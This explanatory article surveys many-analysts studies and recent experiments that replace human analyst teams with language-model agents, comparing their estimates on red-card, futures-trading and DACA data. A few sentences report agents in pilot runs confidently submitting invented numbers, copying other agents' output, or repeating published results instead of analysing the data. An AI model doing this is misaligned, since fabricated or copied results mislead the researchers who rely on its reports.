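# Teams of AI analysts as stand-ins for human many-analysts studies

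## Why analysts with the same data disagree, and how agents came to replace them

In a many-analysts study, independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data and the organisers compare their results. Researchers have run such studies in psychology, economics, finance, political science and brain imaging, and the teams have usually disagreed, sometimes about the direction of an effect. Since 2024, and mostly in 2026, other researchers have repeated the exercise with language-model agents in place of the human teams. These agents are programs that plan an analysis, write and run the code, and report a result without supervision.

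In the best-known human study, *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Every team received the same records of 2,053 players from the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain. Each of the 146,028 rows paired a player with a referee and listed how many matches they had shared and how many red cards the referee had shown the player. Two raters who did not know the research question had scored the players' skin tone from photographs. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that darker-skinned players received more red cards, and nine did not.

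The organisers put the results on a common scale, the odds ratio, where 1 means that skin tone makes no difference to the odds of a red card. The median of the 29 estimates was 1.31, which means the odds were 31 per cent higher at the dark end of the skin-tone scale than at the light end. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Two teams estimated 1.28, but only one of those results was statistically significant. Its 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that the data do not rule out) ran from 1.04 to 1.57, while the other team's ran from 0.77 to 2.13 and so included 1. The largest estimate, 2.93, was not significant either.

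### Forks, specifications and estimands

The teams had identical data, so their results differed because they analyzed it differently. A fork is a point in an analysis where two or more options are defensible. For example, analysts had to decide whether to adjust for the player's position, since defenders may commit more fouls, and whether and how to account for some referees showing more cards than others. They also had to choose between a linear model, a logistic model and a Poisson model for counts. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of covariates, the background variables an analysis adjusts for. The median odds ratio was 1.21 for linear models and 1.34 for logistic models.

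One choice, whether to adjust for a player's club or league, led to an open dispute. The dataset listed only each player's club and league at the time of data collection, but his red cards came from his whole career. Ten teams had adjusted for club or league anyway. One team leader reran some models and found that these adjustments might explain why several teams had found nothing significant. The organisers asked the ten teams to repeat their analyses without the two variables, then let each team decide which version to submit.

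A specification is one complete set of choices, with one option taken at every fork. Six forks with three options each already allow 3⁶ = 729 specifications. The set of all defensible specifications for a question and a dataset is its multiverse. Each human team usually reports only one specification or a handful. To see more of the multiverse, researchers draw a specification curve, which plots the estimates from many specifications in order of size and shows beneath each one the choices that produced it. If all the estimates on the left of the curve come from models that adjust for club, the reader can see that adjusting for club affects the estimate.

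Some analytical choices change the question as well as the method. The question "are dark-skinned players more likely to receive red cards?" does not specify the estimand, the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate. Suppose that defenders receive 6 red cards per 1,000 matches and forwards 3, whatever their skin tone, and that 60 per cent of the dark-skinned players are defenders but only 40 per cent of the light-skinned ones. Dark-skinned players then receive 4.8 cards per 1,000 matches and light-skinned players 4.2. An analyst who compares the two groups directly finds a difference of 14 per cent, while one who compares players in the same position finds none. Both calculations are correct, but the second comes closer to measuring whether referees are biased, while the first describes who gets sent off. In the real study, three teams adjusted for nothing beyond the number of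 matches, and their odds ratios (1.38, 1.39 and 1.71) were all above the median.

Silberzahn and colleagues found little evidence that weaker or biased teams explained the disagreement. Teams with more statistical expertise reported significant effects somewhat more often (78 against 68 per cent), but their estimates varied about as much as those of the other teams. Experts' confidence in a team's method was unrelated to the size of its estimate. The team leaders' beliefs before they saw the data correlated only weakly with their results (0.14), and with 29 teams that correlation is indistinguishable from zero.

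The red-card organisers had fixed the outcome and the main variable. Horizons' *Same data, different conclusions* describes a 2021 project, led by the psychologist Martin Schweinsberg, that let the analysts define the variables themselves. Nineteen analysts tested whether higher-status participants in an online academic forum write more. They measured status by job title, citation counts or whether participants had a doctorate, among other things. Twenty-seven per cent found support for the hypothesis and 20 per cent found the opposite.

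### Standard and nonstandard error

Statisticians have long had a way to measure one source of uncertainty, sampling error, which arises from chance differences between samples. Suppose a team studies 1,000 pupils and estimates that a tutoring scheme raises test scores by 4 points, with a standard error of 1.5. If the team repeated exactly the same analysis on many new samples of 1,000 pupils, its estimates would have a standard deviation of about 1.5.

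Suppose five teams analyse the one sample that exists and report effects of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9 points. Sampling error cannot explain these differences, because all five teams used the same pupils. Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Standard Errors*, introduced the term "nonstandard error" for variation in estimates that comes from analysts' different choices rather than from sampling. With 4,000 pupils, the standard error would fall by half, to 0.75, but the five teams' estimates would not necessarily move closer together.

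To measure the spread, Menkveld and colleagues use the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which covers the middle half of the results. In the example these percentiles are 3 and 5, so the IQR is 2. If the fifth team had mistakenly reported 90 instead of 9, the standard deviation would rise from about 3 to about 39, but the IQR would still be 2. This makes the IQR well suited to results from many analysts, where a few extreme values are common. In the red-card study, the odds ratios cover a range of 2.04 from lowest to highest, but the middle half lies between 1.21 and 1.39, an IQR of only 0.18. Most of the teams were therefore closer to one another than the often-quoted extremes suggest.

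### The human benchmarks

To judge whether agents behave like human teams, researchers need the distribution of results that human teams reported on the same task. Three large studies have served as benchmarks.

The largest is #fincap, the Finance Crowd Analysis Project, organised by Menkveld and colleagues. 164 teams tested the same hypotheses about market trends on 17 years of trading in EuroStoxx 50 index futures, which are contracts on the value of a basket of large European companies. The data contained 720 million trades, according to NEOMA Business School, one of whose economists took part. To test a hypothesis about market efficiency, for instance, a team had to decide how to measure efficiency, how often to sample prices and what counted as an outlier. Each team wrote a short paper, and 34 outside evaluators rated the papers and sent comments. Nonstandard errors were sizeable, and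 an earlier version of the study's paper, by Menkveld, Palan and colleagues (2021), put them "on par with standard errors". They were smaller among papers with more reproducible code or higher ratings, and they shrank after the rounds of peer feedback. Participants had underestimated them.

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues asked 73 teams to test a classic claim in political economy, that immigration reduces public support for social policies. They gave the teams an international survey on the role of government, covering 31 countries and up to five waves between 1985 and 2016, along with the number of immigrants in each country (the stock) and the yearly change in that number (the flow). The teams produced 1,253 models with numerical results. A little more than half of the estimates did not differ significantly from zero,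 about a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 17 per cent were significantly positive. The teams also had to state a verdict on the hypothesis, and some gave separate verdicts for stock and flow. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 of the 89 verdicts, supported it in 23 and called it untestable with these data in 12.

The organisers then tried to trace the disagreement to its sources. They coded 166 decisions and team characteristics and used the 107 that at least three teams shared as explanatory variables. These left 95.2 per cent of the variance in the estimates unexplained. Breznau and colleagues conclude that most of the variation comes from idiosyncratic decisions too small for anyone to notice as decisions. But when they had a computer generate 2,304 models from a list of known options, 23 decisions still explained only about 16 per cent of the variance.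 The options probably interact in ways that adding up their separate effects does not capture, so a large unexplained share does not necessarily mean that the causes cannot be identified.

Researchers also dispute what the 73 teams disagreed on. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the study mixed estimands. It crossed at least two measures of immigration with six outcomes, ranging from jobs to housing, and so tested several hypotheses rather than one. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to recreate the ordinary situation of a social scientist who has a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it, not to find the best test. Engzell's point limits what the spread of results reveals about any single quantity. It matters less when the study is used as a benchmark, provided that the agents receive the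 same loosely worded task as the humans did.

How much of the spread would disappear if the organisers pinned the question down? Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, designed a study around this. They asked 146 teams to estimate the effect of DACA (Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, a US programme that protects some immigrants who arrived as children from deportation and lets them work) on the probability that the people it covered worked full-time. Every team did the task three times on data from the American Community Survey, with less freedom each time:

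| Task | What the organisers fixed | IQR of estimated effects | IQR of sample sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question and data source | 3.1 percentage points | 295,187 |
| 2 | Also the research design, including who counts as treated and untreated | 4.0 percentage points | 29,144 |
| 3 | Also the data cleaning: all teams received one prepared dataset | 2.4 percentage points | effectively 0 |

The increase at the second task surprised the organisers, who attribute it largely to teams that did not follow the prescribed design. Teams agreed most once they all had the same clean data. This suggests that data cleaning, which reviewers seldom inspect, is an important source of disagreement, though the fall in the variance of the estimates was not statistically significant. Peer review, which had narrowed the results in #fincap, made no difference here. Even when teams had the same question, design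 and data, the middle half of their estimates still spanned 2.4 points, so vague questions cannot be the whole explanation.

These organisers all chose their own topics, and they may have chosen unusually contestable ones. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, Nature, April 2026) avoided this by drawing a stratified random sample of 100 articles from 2009 to 2018. For one claim per article, at least five analysts reanalysed the original data as they thought best, giving 504 reanalyses in total. Only 34 per cent of the reanalyses found an effect within 0.05 of the original, measured in Cohen's d (the difference between two groups in units of standard deviations), and 57 per cent came within 0.20. More of the reanalyses, 74 per cent, reached the same conclusion as the original article, while 24 per cent found no effect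 or nothing conclusive and 2 per cent found the opposite.

Those figures are for single reanalyses. All the reanalysts agreed with the original on only 34 of 100 claims, and such full agreement was more common for claims from experiments than for claims from observational data. Sample size made no visible difference, as one would expect if the disagreement is nonstandard error. The true agreement may be somewhat lower, because Aczel and colleagues dropped articles whose results they had failed to reproduce and let the reanalysts read the original article, which could have drawn them towards its method. They note that some reanalysts may also have wanted to say something new, which would have had the opposite effect.

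### AI analysts and synthetic teams

Studies like these are rare because they take so much labour. Menkveld and colleagues estimate that #fincap took about 27 person-years. A single team can instead list the possible analysis choices and have a computer run every combination, but this "multiverse" contains only the options the team thought of. Language-model agents seemed to offer many separate attempts, each making its own analysis choices, without as much human labour.

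An AI analyst is one run of a language-model agent that plans, codes and reports a data analysis by itself. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) uses a typical setup. The agent receives a dataset, a hypothesis and an estimand, along with a Python session, a command line and a file editor. The model writes code, the computer runs it, and the model reads the output before choosing its next step. This repeats until the agent submits its code and a written report with an estimate and a verdict, or reaches a limit of 250 messages or 60 minutes. Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand in advance so that differences in results would reflect different analyses rather than different questions.

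Two runs with the same prompt can produce different analyses because each word is drawn at random. The language model assigns every candidate for the next word a score *s*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to e^(*s*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature, then draws one word. If, when the agent names its method, the model gives "logistic" a probability of 70 per cent and "linear" 30 per cent at a temperature of 1, the value that Bertran and colleagues used, about 30 runs in 100 will choose linear. At a temperature of 0.5 the split would be roughly 84 to 16, and close to zero nearly every run would choose logistic. The chosen word stays in the text and influences everything after it, so a small early difference can lead to a different set of covariates and a different estimate.

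A synthetic team is a set of AI analysts that are run separately on the same dataset and question and treated like the teams in a many-analysts study. The analysts may share one model and one prompt, or the organisers may mix models and instructions. For example, Gao and Xiao (2026) used 150 agents in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, 100 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6. They isolated each agent in its own software container because, in trial runs without isolation, agents found and copied other agents' output. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

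Isolating the agents does not guarantee that each one analyses the data. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents confidently reported invented numbers, and others repeated the published red-card findings from their training data instead of analysing the file. The researchers therefore added an AI auditor, a separate model that reads the full record of each run and checks whether the analysis is methodologically valid. Human benchmarks famous enough to appear in training data call for particular caution.

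The spread of a synthetic team's results may not match the spread among human teams, and only a comparison on the same task can show whether it does. Human analysts differ in training, discipline, software and habit, whereas runs of one model differ through random draws from the same learned probabilities. If the model gives a method almost no probability, that method will almost never appear, however many runs the organisers make. This narrows the spread of results, but errors that no human team would make can widen it again.

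The spread of results might also help to judge research when no correct answer is known. Nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for public pensions, for example, so a supervisor cannot mark an analysis of it right or wrong, whether a person or an AI system produced it. Given the results of many sound analyses, the supervisor could at least see whether the reported result is ordinary or extreme. Human teams are far too expensive to use for each new result. Synthetic teams are cheap enough, but the spread of their results is useful only if it covers the analyses that competent researchers would defend.

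## A direct comparison with 164 human teams on futures trading data

The #fincap project allows a large-scale comparison of human and AI analysts. Its 164 human teams submitted their first estimates in March 2021, before language models could do this kind of analysis. In *AI "Errors"*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) gave the same instructions and six hypotheses to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and collected estimates from 158 runs. The AI estimates mostly had fewer extremes than the human ones. How much narrower their overall spread was depends on whether one compares the reported estimates or standardised versions of them.

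### The task and the agent

Each hypothesis states that one feature of trading in EuroStoxx 50 futures did not change over time, and the analysts had to estimate that feature's average yearly change in per cent. H1 concerns market efficiency, meaning how closely prices follow a random walk. H2 concerns the realised spread, which is roughly the gross profit of a trader who posts an offer and waits for someone to accept it. The other four concern clients, the investors for whom the exchange's members trade. H3 covers their share of trading volume, H4 the realised spread they pay, H5 the share of their trades made with market orders (orders that execute at once), and H6 their trading revenue relative to the volume they traded. H3 and H5 are the simplest to measure, because the dataset marks client trades and market orders.

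Deutsche Börse, which runs the exchange, had supplied the data in confidence, so Huang and colleagues could not send the trades to OpenAI. They gave GPT-5.2 the project's instructions, definitions of the variables and the first few lines of one monthly file. The model wrote a Python script covering all six hypotheses, and the researchers ran it on the full dataset on their own computer. If the script failed or left an estimate missing, the model received the error message and revised the code, up to eight times. A run ended as soon as the script produced a usable estimate and standard error for every hypothesis. GPT-5.2 therefore never explored the data and had no step for checking whether its results were plausible.

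The human teams had about ten weeks and could inspect the data as they liked. O'Donovan (2026), who discussed *AI "Errors"* at a finance conference in Singapore, argues that having to write a paper also made the teams justify and reflect on their choices. The AI runs produced only code and numbers.

### Testing for leaked knowledge of #fincap

An early version of the #fincap paper has been public since November 2021, and Huang and colleagues used a version of GPT-5.2 dated 11 December 2025. The model may therefore have learned in training how the human teams approached the task, and copied their choices. It is unlikely to have copied their estimates, which come from running code on confidential data. Using a different model would not have solved the problem, because the widely used open-weight models are also newer than the paper, and ChronoGPT, a model trained only on text from before a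 given date, could not correctly define a bid-ask spread.

The researchers told GPT-5.2 not to draw on the paper and gave it no web access. They also tested it by giving it the first half of several paragraphs from the published paper, including the abstract, and asking it to write the rest. It did not reproduce the original text. For example, after a passage on how many teams had members with top publications, it invented figures for years since the participants' doctorates. It came closer on a passage about judges, where it distinguished "level noise" from "pattern noise" much as the original does, but it had probably learned about these terms elsewhere, since they come from a well-known book.

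A test of this kind detects only word-for-word memory, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can learn from a document without being able to recite it. They argue that any leakage would have pulled the AI runs towards the human choices, so the true differences are at least as large as those measured. That is plausible at most forks, but the published #fincap paper also warns that averaging daily percentage changes, a common choice among the human teams, can badly distort the results. A model that had learned this warning would have moved away from the human teams. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), for which agents reanalysed published papers, faces the same difficulty and has no test to separate recall from independent analysis.

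### The estimates as reported

The table compares the reported estimates of the 164 human teams and the 158 AI runs. All figures except those in the last column are in per cent per year or percentage points. The 10–90 range is the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles. The last column gives the Anderson-Darling statistic, which measures how much two distributions differ.

| Hypothesis | Median, human | Median, AI | IQR, human | IQR, AI | 10–90 range, human | 10–90 range, AI | Anderson-Darling |
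|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 Market efficiency | −1.1 | −0.2 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 7.5 | 11.61 |
| H2 Realised spread | 0.0 | −0.2 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 28.4 | 25.7 | 0.87 |
| H3 Client share of volume | −3.3 | −3.7 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 73.47 |
| H4 Client realised spread | 0.1 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 27.1 | 16.2 | 5.41 |
| H5 Client market orders | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 120.2 | 52.00 |
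| H6 Client trading revenue | 0.0 | 1.0 | 21.4 | 4.5 | 248.5 | 11.5 | 14.16 |

In Huang and colleagues' figures, the AI runs have a smaller IQR than the human teams on three hypotheses (H1, H3 and H6), an equal one on H4 and a larger one on H2 and H5, although the paper's text says the AI IQR is smaller on most hypotheses, with H5 as the main exception. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is smaller for the AI runs on five of the six. The AI runs therefore usually lacked the extreme results that some human teams reported, but the middle half of their estimates was often about as spread out as the human teams'. On H4, one human team estimated a yearly change of −6,275,383 per cent, while the AI estimates all lay between −96 and 70 per cent.

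On H5, the most extreme estimates came from the AI runs. A tenth of them estimated that the share of market orders grew by at least 120 per cent a year, and the highest estimate was 981 per cent. A share that more than doubles every year soon passes 100 per cent, so these results are almost certainly mistakes. They may come from the field that identifies market orders, which, according to the data description, exists only from November 2009. A script that counted earlier months as having no market orders would find an enormous rise.

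The Anderson-Darling test compares two distributions over their whole range, with extra weight on the tails. The AI and human estimates differ significantly on every hypothesis except H2. The test statistic is largest on H3 and H5, the two simplest hypotheses, but a large statistic need not mean a large practical difference. On H3, most AI runs estimated a decline of about 3.7 per cent a year, while the middle half of the human teams estimated declines of between 2.4 and 3.5 per cent. Both sets of estimates support much the same conclusion about clients' share of trading, yet more than three-quarters of the human estimates fall outside the AI runs' 10th–90th percentile range. This matters for any plan to flag unusual reports by comparing them with AI results.

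Huang and colleagues also conclude that the AI estimates are shifted from the human ones on the more complex hypotheses. This is correct in percentage points, since the AI and human medians differ by 0.9 to 1.0 on H1, H4 and H6 and by 0.5 or less on the other three. But human teams disagreed far more on the complex hypotheses, so relative to the normal disagreement among researchers, the AI runs were further off on the simple ones. The shift is about 15 per cent of the human IQR or less on H1, H4 and H6, compared with a third on H3 and more than half on H5.

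The human figures come from the first stage of #fincap, before the teams had received any comments. The human IQR at that stage averaged 7.2 points over the six hypotheses. Menkveld and colleagues estimate that it fell by 3.4 points, or 47 per cent, over three further stages in which teams read reviews, saw the five best papers and revised their results. That leaves about 3.8 points, compared with an average of 4.5 for the AI figures in the table. The AI results therefore varied less than the first-stage human results, but probably not less than the revised ones.

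### Projecting both groups onto one multiverse

To trace the differences to particular choices, the researchers needed a common list of forks, which the #fincap organisers had already drawn up from the human teams' papers. In a questionnaire after the experiment, every team marked the listed options closest to what it had done and rated the fit, with averages between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5. The list for H1 has seven forks, which allow 1,440 specifications.

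For the AI runs, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read each finished script in a separate process and pick the closest listed option at each fork, citing line numbers as evidence. The process that wrote the code never received the list. The researchers then replaced each analyst's reported estimate with the estimate from the nearest listed specification. For instance, a team that cut off the most extreme 1 per cent of values at each end would count as having cut off 2.5 per cent, the only version on the list. This step, called projection, makes every estimate traceable to a known set of choices, but it drops any choices not on the list.

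| Hypothesis | Median, human | Median, AI | IQR, human | IQR, AI | 10–90 range, human | 10–90 range, AI | Anderson-Darling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 Market efficiency | −4.8 | 3.5 | 28.2 | 3.5 | 13,893.9 | 7.1 | 107.07 |
| H2 Realised spread | 0.5 | 0.5 | 354.1 | 9.1 | 5,039.8 | 12.9 | 26.21 |
| H3 Client share of volume | −3.3 | −3.8 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 147.6 | 0.0 | 93.48 |
| H4 Client realised spread | 0.5 | 2.6 | 15.4 | 6.4 | 20,964.8 | 11.2 | 15.26 |
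| H5 Client market orders | −0.6 | −0.5 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 104.8 | 0.5 | 30.52 |
| H6 Client trading revenue | −4.4 | 0.1 | 60,228.4 | 9.0 | 5,025,971.5 | 13.8 | 35.32 |

After projection, the AI spread is smaller on all six hypotheses by both measures, and the AI and human distributions differ on all six by the Anderson-Darling test. Huang and colleagues lead with this version in their conference slides. But much of the contrast comes from the projection itself. On H2, projection barely changed the AI IQR, from 8.4 to 9.1, but raised the human IQR from 7.5, as reported, to 354.1. In their paper, Huang and colleagues suggest that some teams may have adjusted their treatment of outliers until extreme estimates disappeared, which the standard options would not capture. Menkveld and colleagues had already found that projected estimates predict the reported ones poorly. They used projection to show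 that a few forks can generate a large spread and to identify those forks.

On H1, projection also moves the AI median from −0.2 to 3.5 and the human median from −1.1 to −4.8, widening the gap between them from 0.9 points to 8.3. The reported estimates are therefore better evidence of how closely the AI runs matched the human teams, and the projected ones are useful mainly for studying the effects of single choices.

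The projection is further evidence that the extreme AI results on H5 were mistakes. All the projected AI estimates for H5 lie between −1.1 and −0.1 per cent. None of the listed choices in the runs produces growth of 120 per cent a year, so something else in the code must have caused it.

### Where the choices differ

The next table shows the percentage of human teams and of AI runs that took each option on H1 and H3, the two hypotheses that Huang and colleagues examine in detail. H1 is the more complex of the two.

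| Choice | H1, human | H1, AI | H3, human | H3, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the opening and closing periods | 24 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Exclude weeks in which contracts settle | 16 | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| Treat outliers | 34 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Use daily data | 32 | 1 | 37 | 3 |
| Use monthly data | 23 | 24 | 21 | 82 |
| Use annual data | 45 | 75 | 41 | 15 |
| Model: straight-line trend | 36 | 100 | 35 | 100 |
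| Model: average relative change | 58 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Model: average log difference | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Every AI run used what the paper calls a trend-stationary model, a regression that fits a straight line to the level of the measure over time. Only about 35 per cent of the human teams did the same, while most calculated the average percentage change from one period to the next. No AI run trimmed outliers (dropped extreme values) or winsorised them (replaced them with a cut-off value), whereas about a third of the human teams did one or the other.

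At the three data-cleaning forks, almost all the AI runs did nothing, as did most human teams. At the model fork, all the AI runs chose an option that only a minority of human teams chose. To measure efficiency for H1, analysts who use a variance ratio compare price movements over a short and a long interval, and 67 per cent of the AI runs compared days with months, while only 10 per cent of the human teams did. The choice matters because, as Menkveld and colleagues found, comparisons of short intervals such as seconds and minutes nearly always show a decline in efficiency, while comparisons of days with months show a rise about half the time.

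At some forks, the AI runs agreed with one another less than the human teams did. On H3, 70 per cent of human teams measured volume in contracts and the rest in euros, while the AI runs split almost evenly. On H6, the most influential fork is whether a negative number that becomes more negative has risen or fallen. Seventy-nine per cent of human teams treated it as a fall, compared with about half of the AI runs.

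Huang and colleagues repeated the exercise with three other OpenAI models, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and report their choices on H1 pooled with those of GPT-5.2, 620 runs in all. One run removed the opening and closing periods, one excluded settlement weeks and none treated outliers. This supports their view that the models share a style, at least in data cleaning. They also write in their slides that all four models concentrate on the straight-line trend. But 169 of the 620 runs used relative changes, none of them from GPT-5.2, which puts the share among the other three models at about 37 per cent. The unanimity of GPT-5.2's runs on the statistical model therefore does not extend to OpenAI's models in general.

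### How much each fork contributes

A fork can separate the two groups only if its options lead to different results and the groups choose them at different rates. Huang and colleagues measure both and multiply them. For each option they first estimate a quantile regression,

Q(τ) = α(τ) + β(τ) × D

where D is 1 for analyses that use the option and 0 for the others, and Q(τ) is a chosen percentile of the estimates. At τ = 0.5, β is the difference in the median between analyses with and without the option. They then multiply β by the share of AI runs that chose the option minus the share of human teams that did.

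They illustrate this with an invented case that has two forks, each with options L and R. The estimates average 0 for analysts who choose L twice, 2 for L then R, 8 for R then L, and 10 for R twice. Switching to R therefore adds 8 at the first fork and 2 at the second. At both forks, 40 per cent of humans and 60 per cent of AI analysts choose R, a difference of 0.20. In a simulation with 250 analysts in each group, choosing R raised the median by 8.06 at the first fork and 2.48 at the second. Multiplying each effect by 0.20 gives 1.61 and 0.50, so the first fork contributes about three times as much to the gap between the groups, even though their choices differ equally at both forks.

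With averages instead of medians, the contributions of the two forks add up exactly to the gap. In this example, the human average is 4 and the AI average is 6. The first fork contributes 8 × 0.20 = 1.6 to the gap of 2, and the second contributes 2 × 0.20 = 0.4. The contributions add up because the invented analysts choose independently at each fork. In the real data, certain options tend to occur together, more so in the AI runs than among the human teams. The measured effect of one option then includes part of the effect of the options that tend to accompany it, so these products can rank the forks but cannot divide the gap precisely.

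On H1, the choice of model contributes most to the difference between the AI and human medians. Using relative changes lowers the median by 2.83, measured in the IQR-scaled units that Huang and colleagues use. AI runs used relative changes 58 percentage points less often than human teams, and multiplying the two figures gives a contribution of 1.64. The choice between daily and monthly data comes next at 0.47, and leaving outliers untreated contributes 0.20. Daily data contribute most to the difference in spread on H1, because they lower the 25th percentile a lot and hardly affect the 75th.

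As a check, the researchers also removed all analyses that used a given option and repeated the Anderson-Darling test on the rest. By this method, keeping the settlement weeks is the most important choice on H1, since removing the analyses that kept them lowers the statistic from 107.07 to 3.49. That ranking deserves little weight because only one AI run had dropped those weeks. The repeated test therefore compared a single AI run with 27 human teams and could hardly have found a large difference.

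### When a departure from human practice is an improvement

Averaging relative changes can overstate growth when the data are noisy. Suppose clients' share of volume alternates daily between 40 and 50 per cent, with no trend. Each rise is 25 per cent and each fall 20 per cent, so the average daily change is +2.5 per cent. Over 250 trading days, this adds up to an apparent increase of 625 per cent a year. A straight line fitted to the same data is practically flat. Log differences also avoid the problem, because the logarithms of 50/40 and 40/50 cancel.

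The error grows with the number of periods in a year. When Menkveld and colleagues applied the relative-change model to H1, the median estimate was −23,000 per cent a year with daily data, −200 per cent with monthly data and −4.56 per cent with annual data. The other two models showed no such pattern.

Both papers attribute the bias to Jensen's inequality, which they take to mean that the product of the average daily ratios is less than the average ratio over the whole period. This does not hold in general. If the daily ratios are independent, the two quantities are equal. In the example above the inequality is reversed, because the average daily ratio of 1.025 implies growth of about 5 per cent every two days when the true figure is zero. The bias is also not always downward in the projected results. Daily relative changes produce extreme negative estimates on H1 but extreme positive ones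 on H3, probably because some measures of market efficiency rise as prices become less efficient, so an upward error in the measure counts as a fall in efficiency. The bias makes the method unsuitable for noisy daily data, and the AI runs did better here than the human teams that used it.

Menkveld (2026), in a blog post also titled *AI "Errors"*, calls this a "benevolent" type of AI error because it undoes a bias. The post's chart shows human estimates below −100,000 per cent for some trends and no AI estimates that low. However, these are projected estimates. The 10th percentile of the human teams' H1 estimates is about −13,900 per cent after projection but was only −23.7 per cent as reported. Most teams whose listed choices lead to absurd results must have done something else in practice that avoided them. The AI runs therefore improved on the human reports by much less than the chart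 suggests.

### Cleaning data that the agent cannot see

Analysts often decide how to treat outliers after looking at the data or at a strange first result, but GPT-5.2 could do neither. Its instructions also described the data as "clean", which they defined only as all files having the same format, but the word may still have discouraged further cleaning. The instructions told it to process the files month by month, which may help explain why 82 per cent of the runs used monthly data on H3.

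Lack of access to the data does not fully explain why GPT-5.2 almost never took these steps, since it could have written any of them into its code. A script can winsorise values at fixed percentiles without its author seeing them. Leaving out the first and last half-hour of trading requires only some knowledge of how markets open and close, and the instructions gave the rule for when contracts expire, which is enough to identify the settlement weeks. Most human teams did not take these steps either, although they could see the data.

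The experiment shows that GPT-5.2 rarely cleans data unprompted when it writes code for a dataset it cannot inspect. It does not show whether the model would do so after seeing a plot or an estimate of 981 per cent. O'Donovan asks whether the paper has found "an LLM problem or a prompt problem" and suggests testing this by giving the agent a checklist that covers outliers and sampling frequency, asking it for several plausible approaches, or having it draft a plan and then criticise and revise it. Gao and Xiao, whose agents tested similar hypotheses on US market data, report that the agents disagreed mostly on decisions where human researchers also differ.

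### Human practice as a standard

Huang and colleagues checked whether the AI runs differed from the human teams only because some of those teams did poor work. They selected the teams that ranked in the top quarter on all three of the members' qualifications and publications, the reproducibility of their code, and the reviewers' ratings. Only eight teams qualified. After projection, their medians were close to those of all 164 teams. On H1, for example, the median was −4.5 for the eight teams, −4.8 for all teams, and 3.5 for the AI runs.

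Eight teams are enough to show a large difference in direction. All eight had negative projected estimates on H1, while at least three-quarters of the AI runs had positive ones. If the teams' estimates had been drawn at random from the same distribution as the AI runs, the chance of eight negative results would have been below 1 in 65,000. The caveat about projection applies here too, since more than half of the AI runs originally reported a decline in efficiency.

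The eight teams provide much less evidence about spread, because the quartiles of eight numbers depend on two or three teams. Their IQR is 2.1 points on H2 and 3.4 on H4, smaller than the AI IQRs of 9.1 and 6.4. In the full sample, the human IQR was larger than the AI IQR on both. Some of the human spread probably comes from weaker work. The complete #fincap results also indicate this, since Menkveld and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in reviewers' ratings went with a 33 per cent smaller IQR. O'Donovan describes the comparison with the eight teams as suggestive but limited in statistical power.

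Even excellent human teams can be wrong. Huang and colleagues define an "AI error" as a systematic departure from the human distribution, reasoning that human results reflect accepted practice, but they take no position on whether any particular departure is wrong. Menkveld says in his post that the human standard "can be debated". O'Donovan would reserve "error" for clear faults, such as coding mistakes and wrong units, and call defensible but unusual choices "divergences". By that distinction, the extreme growth rates on H5 are errors and the straight-line trend is a divergence.

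The right standard for judging the AI results depends on their use. If the aim is to predict what human teams would report, the results should be compared with the human distribution, biases included, and the 158 runs don't match it on five of six hypotheses. Finding out how market efficiency changed requires comparison with the true trend, which nobody knows. Human practice is still good evidence of what the question means in finance, where 79 per cent of researchers read "change" in a negative number the same way, but the popularity of averaging relative changes doesn't show that the arithmetic works on noisy daily data.

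The two spreads also measure different things, because one model produced all 158 AI runs. O'Donovan compares the variation among them to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors call occasion noise, the variation in a single judge's sentences from one day to the next. A narrower AI spread is therefore partly to be expected from the design. O'Donovan recommends adding models from other companies, such as Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok. The three older OpenAI models give some reason to think this would help, since they brought back the relative-change method, which GPT-5.2 never used, though they cleaned the data no more often than GPT-5.2 did. Researchers would need data with a known answer, such as simulated trades with a built-in trend, to test whether a wider mix of models would also be more accurate.

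## Direct comparisons with human teams on two immigration questions

Two other experiments from 2026 each gave coding agents a task about immigration that human teams had already done. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Unlike GPT-5.2 in the experiment with futures trades, they can inspect the data and revise an analysis after a strange result.

### DACA and full-time work

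In April 2026 the economist Serafin Grundl compared three AI agents with the 146 human teams that had estimated how DACA affected full-time work. The agents were Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, and Codex with GPT-5.4. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*, the agents and the humans generally had similar median estimates. Each model's estimates varied substantially between runs, but the distributions of human estimates had wider tails.

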